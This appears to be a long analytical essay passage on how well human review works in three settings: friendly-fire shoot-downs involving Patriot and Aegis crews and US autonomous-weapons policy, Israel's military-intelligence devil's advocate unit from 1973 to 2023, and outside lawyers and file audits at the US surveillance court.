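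The US Navy's Aegis system can also launch missiles without human input, but Kahn and colleagues describe a different attitude to it. Several trained sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may be faulty, and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. If time is short, however, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy, which is roughly what the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Scepticism towards the machine can also be dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The comparison illustrates two kinds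 of error, but a handful of accidents in very different conditions cannot show which service's approach is safer.

### The Gettysburg

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, an Aegis crew trusted its equipment too much. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the carrier's aircraft had attacked hours earlier. The jet's two aviators ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

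The Navy's 152-page investigation, which it released in redacted form a year later, found that several things had gone wrong at once. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* give detailed accounts.

Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The Gettysburg's IFF had broken down repeatedly, partly because of software problems that turned out to affect other ships too. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the ship had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land.

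The crew also had poor information. The plan for the air wing's defensive flights had not reached every unit. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship was supposed to direct the group's air defence, yet it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

None of this fully explains the decision, because the investigators concluded that the captain had enough information to know better. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, although others aboard had often seen it fail, so they took the lack of a friendly response as meaningful. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. The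 Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues who step in when someone is making a mistake.

The Gettysburg case is closer to approval without proper examination than the Tornado case, because the Gettysburg's crew failed to use the evidence they had against the launch, while the Patriot crew had very little such evidence. Even so, the Gettysburg's captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it, so he was not simply accepting a machine's recommendation.

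Fatigue may have contributed to the shoot-down, since it was the middle of the night and the ship had just faced a Houthi attack. But these accounts of the investigation describe distraction, pressure and a high pace of operations, and none lists fatigue as a cause, so shorter watches might not have prevented it.

The failure continued after the launches. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ reports that calls to stop were ignored or not heard.

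The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The software fixes should make correct identification easier. It is harder to tell whether crews now check that their equipment works before they rely on it, and the public findings do not measure this.

### The shoot-downs of 2026

On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The US was at war with Iran at the time. All six crew members survived. Two days later, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), The Aviationist relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery, had fired the shots. It asked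 why the pilot had not identified the F-15Es, since both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. In September the Congressional Research Service listed all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the strait on 4 December after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

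Neither official description explains why the person who fired mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. The cause could have been a careless approval, a broken transponder, missing flight information or exhaustion, and each would need a different remedy. The cases show that friendly fire remains a danger when friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles and drones, including when the shooter is another pilot.

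### What US policy requires of human judgement

Hawley writes that for some 20 years systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, developers and commanders said they met it even if this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can also exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where to place a battery, which mode it should use and what it may engage. The directive also calls for realistic testing, training that teaches operators the system's limits, and displays that trained operators can readily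 understand.

The directive requires a special review by senior officials for most new autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify. The exemption is reasonable when crews have only seconds to respond, but crews shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18s under the same conditions.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that design largely determines how much oversight is possible once a weapon is in service, and proposes certification before the military awards a contract. Patriot's history supports part of this, since its automatic mode gave crews few chances to intervene. But the software was the same in this respect in 1984, when guidance warned against that mode, as in the years when commanders came to rely on it. A certificate would therefore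 need renewing as doctrine, training and staffing change. Part of the test could use a simulator to present ordinary crews with simulated enemy missiles and friendly aircraft that the software had mislabelled as missiles. Examiners would count the mistaken launches the crews stopped and the enemy missiles they let through.

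## Israel's devil's advocate unit in military intelligence, 1973 to 2023

Investigators faulted the crew of the Gettysburg for not voicing their concerns. Mandated dissent is meant to prevent such silence by making objection somebody's job. Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as AMAN, has had an office for this purpose for about 50 years. The office's Hebrew name means roughly "review department", but Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase for "the opposite is more likely". Its staff review AMAN's assessments of what Israel's enemies can do and intend to do. The army uses these assessments to decide, for example, how many troops to keep on a border.

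### The failure of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on 6 October 1973. According to Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, the assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it could neutralise Israel's air force, and that Syria would not fight alone, had misled AMAN. Reports from well-placed Egyptian sources had supported this assumption. But in October 1972 President Sadat told his commanders that he would attack without waiting for new weapons. Israel soon learned of this, but AMAN's leaders refused to believe he would do it. In April 1973 excellent sources warned of an attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed it at Syria's request, and the quiet May made AMAN more confident. When the Egyptian army massed at the Suez Canal that autumn, AMAN explained the build-up as an exercise.

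Prime Minister Golda Meir set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. AMAN had been the only body producing a national intelligence assessment, so the commission recommended that others, including the Mossad and the foreign ministry, produce their own. It also recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), that idea never took hold because the agencies and successive prime ministers opposed it. The review department dates from the same period, and The Cipher Brief, a US security news site, traces it to the commission's recommendations.

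AMAN also required individuals to voice dissent. Before the war, it had ignored warnings from Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant on Southern Command's intelligence staff. Afterwards, it told anyone who disagreed with an official assessment to circulate a "different opinion" memo.

### Access without power

Kuperwasser headed AMAN's research division until 2006, so part of the unit's job was to criticise his own division's work. In his 2007 account, the unit regularly criticises the division's products and writes papers arguing against them. It also writes about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Its memos go directly to the head of AMAN and all major decision-makers. He describes the staff as very experienced, creative and respected by the analysts they criticise.

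The unit can therefore reach senior leaders, but it cannot stop or delay an assessment, and nobody has to answer its arguments. Colonels led it for much of its history, but a year after the 2023 attack, The Cipher Brief reported that it had shrunk to a handful of staff.

The fullest history is *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew book by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza from the Israeli military's publishing house. The book acknowledges that many people, including heads of Israel's intelligence research bodies, doubt the unit's value. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of the book, adds that Tamir Hayman, who led military intelligence (AMAN) from 2018 to 2021, turned the unit into a civilian body. According to the review, the book finds that the unit's effectiveness depends heavily on how much AMAN's chief trusts the unit's head. This makes the unit weakest when it is most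 needed, because a chief who is sure of an assessment has the least reason to value someone who disputes it.

An intelligence chief can also sponsor the unit without doubting his own forecasts. The book thanks Aharon Haliva, AMAN's chief at the time, for supporting its publication. Bar-Joseph notes that in September 2022 Haliva had publicly predicted at least five years of quiet in Gaza.

### Right about Lebanon and about a missile

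Former members of the unit describe some of its cases in a chapter of the same book, *The Review Department Through Four Stories*, by Even, Kashi and Israel. They acknowledge that the chapter is one side's testimony.

In the late 1990s Israeli troops held a strip of southern Lebanon, where the Lebanese movement Hezbollah kept attacking them. AMAN expected that a withdrawal without Syria's agreement would bring more attacks, aimed at Israel itself. In March 1998 the unit issued a formal paper arguing that attacks would instead fall considerably, at least for some years, because Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon would not want to endanger a gain they had long sought. AMAN's leaders discussed the paper in several meetings but kept their view, so the unit failed to persuade the analysts it was meant to influence. Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999, was already determined to withdraw, and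 his office reportedly found the unit's papers useful. The army left in May 2000, and attacks along the border did fall, although Israel and Hezbollah fought a war six years later.

The other case began in April 2003, when Colonel Shlomo Kashi, then the unit's head, was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers. They asked whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit ships. Kashi reasoned that Iran made coastal missiles and gave Hezbollah almost everything it asked for, and that Hezbollah was unlikely to refuse them. He searched the files and found several reports suggesting that Hezbollah already had a missile called the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence the next day. Naval intelligence drafted a reply but never sent it. The draft said that the reports were familiar and that Iran would not give such an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation. Kashi rechecked the question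 every month for three years and found nothing new. On 14 July 2006, a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli warship Hanit and killed four of its crew.

The inquiry into the attack at first blamed a lack of intelligence. Kashi had not been invited to the meeting, but he learned of it by chance and asked to attend. After he described his letter, the chief of staff had the intelligence part of the inquiry redone.

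These cases show that a small office can find errors that a large organisation has missed. But former members of the unit chose the cases, and they don't say how many times the unit dissented and AMAN was right, so nobody can calculate the unit's false alarm rate.

### Why compulsory dissent is easy to discount

An office that must always disagree objects to every mistaken assessment, but its objections do not show which assessments are mistaken. For someone who sees only that the unit has objected, the odds that an assessment is wrong change as follows:

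odds after = odds before × P(objection if wrong) / P(objection if right)

If 5% of assessments are seriously wrong, and the unit objects to 60% of those and 10% of the rest, its objection raises the probability of serious error from 5% to 24%. If the unit has to object to everything, the probability stays at 5%. Its arguments may still be good, but a busy general has to read and judge them, because the objection alone gives no indication of whether the assessment is wrong.

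According to Even and colleagues, the unit rarely writes formal contrary papers, which gives those papers weight. But the researchers also explain that such a paper is a thought exercise, whose conclusion the head of the unit may or may not believe. In *The Perfect Storm* (2025), a Hebrew essay on the failure of 2023, Kuperwasser says a main reason the unit lost influence was that readers knew its opposite assessment was not necessarily its own opinion.

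Readers can also get used to worst-case papers, since most of the disasters they describe never happen. People get used to warnings too, as Even and colleagues remark.

### What the unit wrote in September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel, carried out a massacre and took hostages. AMAN had believed that Israel's military strength deterred Hamas and that Hamas wanted quiet.

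The public account of the unit's role comes from the press. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report quoting a letter the unit's head wrote on 3 December, after the attack. In it he said he had challenged the basic assessment of Hamas four times. He sent notes to all decision-makers in the military and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made the argument in a speech at AMAN's annual assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly discussion before AMAN's chief the next day.

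The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, showed signs of recovery. He had an interest in showing he had warned his superiors, but anyone with access to the two notes could check his account. The Cipher Brief also mentions two assessments from that month.

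Kuperwasser is more cautious, writing that it is not known whether the unit disagreed with the research division about Hamas's intentions in Gaza, let alone about the scale of the attack, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. He also relays reports that about two weeks before the attack, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked AMAN to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. AMAN gave the task to the head of the research division's Palestinian desk rather than to the review department, and the desk found no reason to change its view. If both accounts are right, AMAN asked the people responsible for the assessment to check it at about the time its official dissenter was circulating notes against it.

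### Warnings from outside the unit

The most specific warnings came from lower ranks. An experienced noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, AMAN's signals intelligence unit, whom the press calls V., analysed a Hamas exercise and concluded that Hamas was preparing a real operation. A 2024 study by IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes an email in which she wrote that the plan was no longer only on paper. It also quotes a senior intelligence officer, who replied to her warnings that the plan sounded "imaginary". Lawfare describes Israeli reports that, weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 had detailed information about Hamas training to invade and take up to 250 hostages.

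What happened to V.'s warning is in dispute. Swan (2026), in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*, reports that the army dismissed the officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary". Ganot (2026), in *'Targeted killing'*, uses court files to report the account of the officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror. He says that he ordered the analysis himself, that the quoted exchange took place before V.'s full findings had circulated, and that he encouraged her to dig deeper. In one message he wrote, "there seems to be quite a lot of gold here to mine".

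Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras also reported unusual activity. Bar-Joseph cites evidence that intelligence officers in the Gaza Division belittled their reports, and other evidence that the division took in the reports, which then got lost on the way to more senior ranks. A devil's advocate might help with the first problem, but it cannot use reports it never receives, so the second would need a different remedy.

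Kuperwasser says that before the attack nobody wrote a "different opinion" memo, which AMAN had created for such cases, and that V.'s warning went to only a few people. He thinks a formal memo would have reached senior ranks and required a response. In 2007 he had noted that analysts seldom wrote these memos and suggested that the official assessments might already include their opinions. In 2025 he described a culture that firmly suppressed dissenting voices, where speaking up took great courage. Even when anyone may write a memo, few people will if it could damage their reputation.

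### Did it agree, go unheard or lack evidence?

If the unit gave no warning of an invasion, it may have shared the common assumption or lacked the evidence to make a convincing case. It may instead have dissented without effect.

If the head's letter is accurate, the unit did not share the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. But it may have shared the belief that Hamas could do only limited damage. The published passages of the letter mention a confrontation, which could have meant rocket fire, but not thousands of men crossing the border. In February 2025 the Israeli military published its own inquiries. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence sources said the main failure was that the whole establishment had not considered that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion. AMAN learned only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners, that Hamas had come close to launching one on three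 earlier occasions in 2022 and 2023.

The letter and Kuperwasser's judgement are both consistent with the unit having dissented without effect. The published passages of the letter do not show whether anyone replied to the notes, asked for more evidence or considered moving troops. Some readers may have weighed the thesis and rejected it, which would be a mistake but not rubber-stamping. A prediction of trouble "soon" also gave commanders little to act on.

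Lack of evidence is plausibly part of the explanation. Bar-Joseph lists severe gaps in what Israel collected about Gaza. AMAN had stopped running agents there more than ten years earlier, disbanded its unit for public sources in 2021 and stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies. However, it had obtained versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022, and it had V.'s analysis. The unit's head gave political reasons for his thesis, and the quoted passages mention neither the plan nor the exercises. Combining his argument about why Hamas would attack with V.'s about how would have made a much stronger case, but nothing published shows that he had seen her analysis.

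The most likely explanation combines all three. The unit seems to have dissented about intentions, perhaps without imagining the scale, and without using the best evidence that AMAN held. This is provisional because it depends heavily on one letter and on documents that are still secret. The military's inquiries assigned no personal responsibility, as Zitun reported when they came out. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that there was still no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

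By the night before the Hamas attack, it was probably too late for general dissent to help. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers received at least five signals, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza. They explained each one away, mainly because similar things had happened before without an attack. Amit Saar, then head of the research division, later said he could not have changed the prevailing view of Hamas in one night.

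The two failures also differed in how much intelligence officials disagreed. In Milshtein (2026), *50 years and one day*, Bar-Joseph says that many people in AMAN warned of war in 1973 and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A single official dissenter is easier to dismiss when nearly every other expert agrees. The Agranat reforms were supposed to prevent such unanimity. By 2023 at least five intelligence bodies shared responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but Kuperwasser says they used similar information and methods and had no productive arguments with each other.

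### Experiments on assigned dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested assigned dissent in small groups. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups to reach a recommendation on a business case. Some groups looked for consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which some members criticised the proposal of the rest. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics also had to build a rival proposal from opposite assumptions. Both forms of dissent produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to go on working together.

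Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who received an expert's recommendation together with a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than those who received the recommendation alone.

These experiments left open whether it matters that the critic is only playing a part. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters had asked someone to argue that view. It also varied whether the others knew the role-player's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the role-players. A possible reason is that people feel less need to rethink their position when they know the critic may not believe the criticism.

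This matches Kuperwasser's explanation for the unit's loss of influence, but the experiments are weak evidence about an office that has dissented for 50 years. The participants usually worked on one problem for a short time and had no careers or reputations at stake. They had not read years of earlier warnings that came to nothing, and the critic did not need their goodwill afterwards. The satisfaction results suggest that, over time, an organisation may shrink or bypass an office that makes its members uncomfortable. The researchers also mostly rated the quality of ideas and recommendations, whereas AMAN needed a correct forecast about an enemy who was hiding his plans.

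Sincere dissenters alone may not be enough, because an organisation cannot order people to disagree sincerely. AMAN's "different opinion" memo depended on such dissenters and produced nothing before the attack. A unit could combine assigned and sincere dissent by labelling each paper as either an exercise or a statement of what the unit believes and how likely it thinks that is. Readers could then give the second kind more weight, particularly if the unit published how often its past estimates had proved right.

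Some Israeli critics want broader changes. In *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research*, Hertz argues that an artificial device such as the review department cannot break the frame through which analysts see an enemy. He wants every study to analyse the full range of the enemy's possible actions. Shelah, in *The Question Is Not How the Room Looks*, doubts that any structural reform is enough while rigid hierarchy and conformity govern discussion. By contrast, *The Devil's Advocate* argues that a culture of criticism needs an institution to survive, because people will not reliably look for their own blind spots.

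### One visible failure and the invisible successes

The unit existed to prevent surprises like the 2023 attack, so critics can reasonably treat the attack as evidence that the method doesn't work. Defenders can answer that when a corrected assessment averts a war, nobody notices the success.

How much one failure proves depends on what the unit's supporters claim. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the unit is useless and that it averts 30% of disasters that would otherwise happen. If a disaster then occurs, the probability that the unit is useful falls only from 50% to 41% (0.7 / 1.7), because even a useful unit would fail to avert it 70% of the time. If the claim was that the unit averts 90%, the probability falls to 9%. The attack therefore refutes the belief that the unit made Israel safe from surprise, but it is weak evidence about whether the unit is worth the salaries of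 a few people.

Even and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. They reject counting how often the unit was right, because if it were generally more accurate than the research division, AMAN should replace the division with it. They would instead judge the unit by whether it makes senior officers and analysts think more carefully, and they argue that it needs to be right only a few times to justify its negligible cost. But the unit may also give false reassurance, because having an office for dissent makes it easier to believe that intelligence has changed how it thinks. Milshtein recalls that senior defence officials, marking 50 years since the 1973 war shortly before the attack, insisted that ways of thinking in intelligence had fundamentally changed.

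Prevented failures can also leave some evidence. If the unit changes an assessment, the archive should contain the old version, the objection and the new version. But in three of the four cases the book selects, the unit hardly changed what AMAN did. AMAN rejected the unit's view on Lebanon, naval intelligence did not answer the missile letter, and by the chapter's own account the unit's contribution to discovering a Syrian nuclear reactor was limited.

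AMAN could test the method more directly by giving the unit old assessments, some right and some wrong, with the names and places disguised and the evidence available at the time attached. If the unit doubted the wrong ones no more than the right ones, its dissent would be a formality. AMAN could also ask decision-makers to write down how likely they consider a surprise attack before and after reading each of the unit's papers. If their estimates never changed, even when the arguments were good, they would be rubber-stamping the official assessment despite the unit's objections.

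## Outside lawyers in the US surveillance court

In the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an outside lawyer can sometimes argue against a surveillance request before a judge who has to rule on it, whereas Israel's devil's advocate unit writes to officials who are free to ignore it. Congress created the court in 1978 to review requests to tap communications or search property for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from the federal district judges, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

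To approve a request, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses or is about to use the phone, account or building in question. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can then apply to renew it. The judge usually hears only from the government. The same is true of requests for ordinary wiretaps, but a defendant may later challenge the wiretap in court. Targets of this court's orders have generally had no such chance, so the judge may be the only person outside the executive branch who ever examines the case.

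### Two ways to count approvals

The Department of Justice (2026) reported 254 final applications for surveillance or searches in 2025. The court approved all 250 of the applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with changes. Approval rates above 99% in earlier years led critics to call the court a rubber stamp.

The same report also gives figures from the courts' administrators, who count applications as the government first proposes them:

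| Outcome of proposed applications, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described how the court reviews surveillance applications in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The government normally submits a near-final draft of an application at least seven days ahead. One of the court's own lawyers checks it, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge may then ask for more facts, set conditions or call a hearing. Once the government knows what the judge thinks, it files a final version or drops the request. A count of final applications therefore leaves out most of the court's objections.

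In a second letter that October, Walton (2013) reported that the court had prompted substantive changes to 24.4% of the matters submitted from July to September. He warned that it can be a judgement call whether a change is substantive and whether the court caused it. Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that the court knew by July that it was under scrutiny, so its judges may have been stricter than usual. The court changed or refused at least part of 39% of proposals in 2025, which weakens this objection. But the two counts use different definitions, so they don't show that the court has become stricter.

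These figures are good evidence that someone reads the applications and that this review leads to changes. But a change may only shorten an order or add a reporting duty, and neither count shows how often the court approves surveillance it should have refused. Walton also pointed out that other courts rejected only five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. That may mean prosecutors rarely submit weak requests, or that those judges are too lenient as well. As with any approval rate, determining which explanation is right requires cases that are known to be bad.

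### The Carter Page applications

The Justice Department's Inspector General found four such cases. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained an order and three renewals to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In August 2016 FBI lawyers had considered it a "close call" whether they had probable cause. Reports from Christopher Steele, a private source, then persuaded them that they did.

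In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, his Senate testimony as Inspector General, Horowitz (2019) counted seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. The claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election rested entirely on Steele's reports. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports, but the FBI team did not pass it on to the Department's lawyers, and the renewals left it out. All four applications also omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with certain Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees had judged him candid.

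Horowitz did not speculate about whether the court would have refused the applications if it had known all this. He found no evidence of deliberate misconduct by the case agents, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. The agents made these errors even though they had expected close scrutiny of the applications. A conscientious judge could have read every page and still approved the applications, because they omitted the most important evidence against approval.

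### Twenty-nine other applications

Horowitz's office then examined whether the problem was more widespread. After the court complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI introduced a rule in 2001 requiring agents to keep a "Woods File" with a document to support every factual statement in an application. A supervisor had to check the file and sign a form before the application went to court.

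The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) covers 29 applications to surveil Americans, from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, about 20 per application on average. After its own review, the Department reported 209 errors in 27 of the applications to the court. The auditors counted another 209 statements whose support was missing from the file but turned up elsewhere.

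The Department judged four of the 209 errors material, meaning they could have influenced the decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined it. One application said a target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted that he had made the remarks to provoke the police. Of the other 205 errors, 93 were departures from the source document, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors. The rest were unsupported facts or misidentified sources.

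Lawfare calls the mistakes mostly technical. The FBI noted that the first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which reviewers had flagged 64, or 2.4%. That is a fair defence of the typical statement, but an order depends on the whole application. The four material errors were in three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten. The sample was not random, so this rate may not hold for other applications. The Department also judged the seriousness of its own errors, and the Inspector General took no position on it. The audit did not look for relevant facts that agents had omitted, which had been among the worst faults in the Page case.

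The supervisors may have been rubber-stamping. A signature was usually the only record of their review, so the auditors could not tell whether the supervisors had compared the statements with the documents. More than 400 lapses in 29 applications suggest that many had not done so carefully. But nobody can calculate what share of errors the supervisors caught, because errors they caught before signing would have left no record.

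### A lawyer for the other side

Congress tried to make the court less one-sided with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. The law requires a panel of at least five people whom the court can appoint as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") to argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain technology. According to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a page by the privacy campaign group EPIC, the court "shall" appoint one in a case with a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds this inappropriate. In any other case it "may" appoint one.

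EPIC's *Reforming 702* reports that the court had made only 25 such appointments by the end of 2021. The FBI alone had more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020, or over 280 for each appointment. Most applications raise no new legal question, so a low number is not in itself a failure. But *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study of the first five years, found that the court appointed nobody in several cases that seemed obviously novel, and called the record "mixed at best". In testimony quoted in emptywheel's *USA Freedom Act Booster Misses Opportunity to Note FISC Blew Off USAF* (2017), a witness said the court had occasionally declined an amicus because it did not need help. Judges are most likely to think they need no help when they already feel sure of the answer.

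The prospect of facing an opponent may also lead the government to withdraw requests. According to the emptywheel blog post *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), the government dropped the three requests to avoid review by an amicus. If so, counting appointments understates the panel's influence.

In January 2025 the court appointed an amicus and then refused an application to let the FBI use a new surveillance technique, which remains secret. The court ruled that the government had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the targeted facilities. An outside lawyer should be most useful on questions like this, about how a legal test applies to a new technique. But the announcement by ODNI (2025) does not describe what the amicus argued, and the judge might have refused the application without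 an amicus.

When an amicus loses, the matter normally ends there. The government can appeal a refusal to a higher surveillance court but has no reason to appeal an approval, and the target does not know about the approval. *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court* (2024) proposes letting amici flag approvals for the higher court, which would decide whether to review them. This would give errors in the government's favour some chance of being corrected.

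### The 2024 law and the lapse of 2026

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 changed both the court's procedure and the government's duties towards it. Every application must now include a certificate that it is accurate and complete, along with any evidence the applicant knows of that might clear the target. Applications must also identify and corroborate information from political sources or press reports. Both requirements address what went wrong in the Page case. But applicants have to disclose only what they know, and in the Page case the agents had kept important facts from the lawyers.

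The same judge must now generally hear all renewals of an order against an American. A judge who remembers the first application may notice when the government's account changes, but may also be reluctant to doubt an order they have already approved.

The law also lets the court appoint several amici at once, but the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, objects that the law confines them to issues the court has identified. This restriction removes much of the value of an outside critic, who might notice a problem the judge has missed. The Brennan Center prefers the Lee-Leahy amendment, which the Senate passed 77 to 19 in 2020 but never became law. The amendment would have extended the presumption in favour of an amicus to other kinds of cases, including those involving activities protected by the First Amendment. Surveillance of someone connected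 to a presidential campaign could well have qualified.

Since then, Congress has mostly argued about Section 702. Under this programme, the court approves the rules once a year, and the agencies choose which foreigners abroad to monitor without court approval for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025. The 2024 law renewed the programme only until 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions, and Guariglia (2026), in *Keep Pushing*, welcomed one of them as ten more days to press for reform. The authority lapsed on 12 June. Collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The expiry date never applied to the court's individual orders against people such as Page.

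In November the government asked Congress to restore the programme. By mid-month Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, or whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant rule would add a human review but could overload the court. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025, about 29 for every application the court received that year. A new law would probably exempt some searches, and the FBI would presumably make fewer, but the court would still need many more judges and staff to examine each request properly.

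The court reportedly criticised the government's handling of the programme in its March opinion. The 2024 law set a 180-day deadline for reviewing such opinions for publication. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline passed in September without a release. Laperruque (2026) complained in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the opinion was still secret at the end of October. Opinions that criticise the government are some of the best evidence that the court does not simply approve what it receives, but the government controls the release of this one.

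### An opponent in court or a check of the files

An amicus has two advantages over an official dissenter inside an intelligence agency. The judge who hears the argument must give a ruling and can stop the surveillance. But an amicus seldom appears and has to work with the government's account of the facts. Page's case did not obviously raise a new legal question, so the 2015 law would probably not have required an amicus. If the court had appointed one anyway, the amicus could have asked how the FBI had tested Steele's reports, and a direct question might have forced an answer. But the amicus would have had little reason to ask whether Page had once helped another agency.

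The court depends on the government even for information about the government's own checks. In 2020, during the audit, the FBI searched for all its Woods Files since 2015. At least 183 were missing or incomplete, including the four the auditors already knew about. In November 2020 the Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of them, but did not say how many it had needed to reassemble.

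Checks of the files can find errors that neither a judge nor an amicus would see, because the checkers compare each statement with its source. The checks also cover more cases. At the time of the audit, Justice Department lawyers visited 25 to 30 FBI field offices a year and checked at least one application in each. The FBI's own lawyers checked one or two per office every six months. But these checks came after the court had approved the surveillance. The Department's lawyers also told each office in advance which applications they would check, much as supervisors had warned airport screeners of covert tests. The Department has since stopped giving advance notice.

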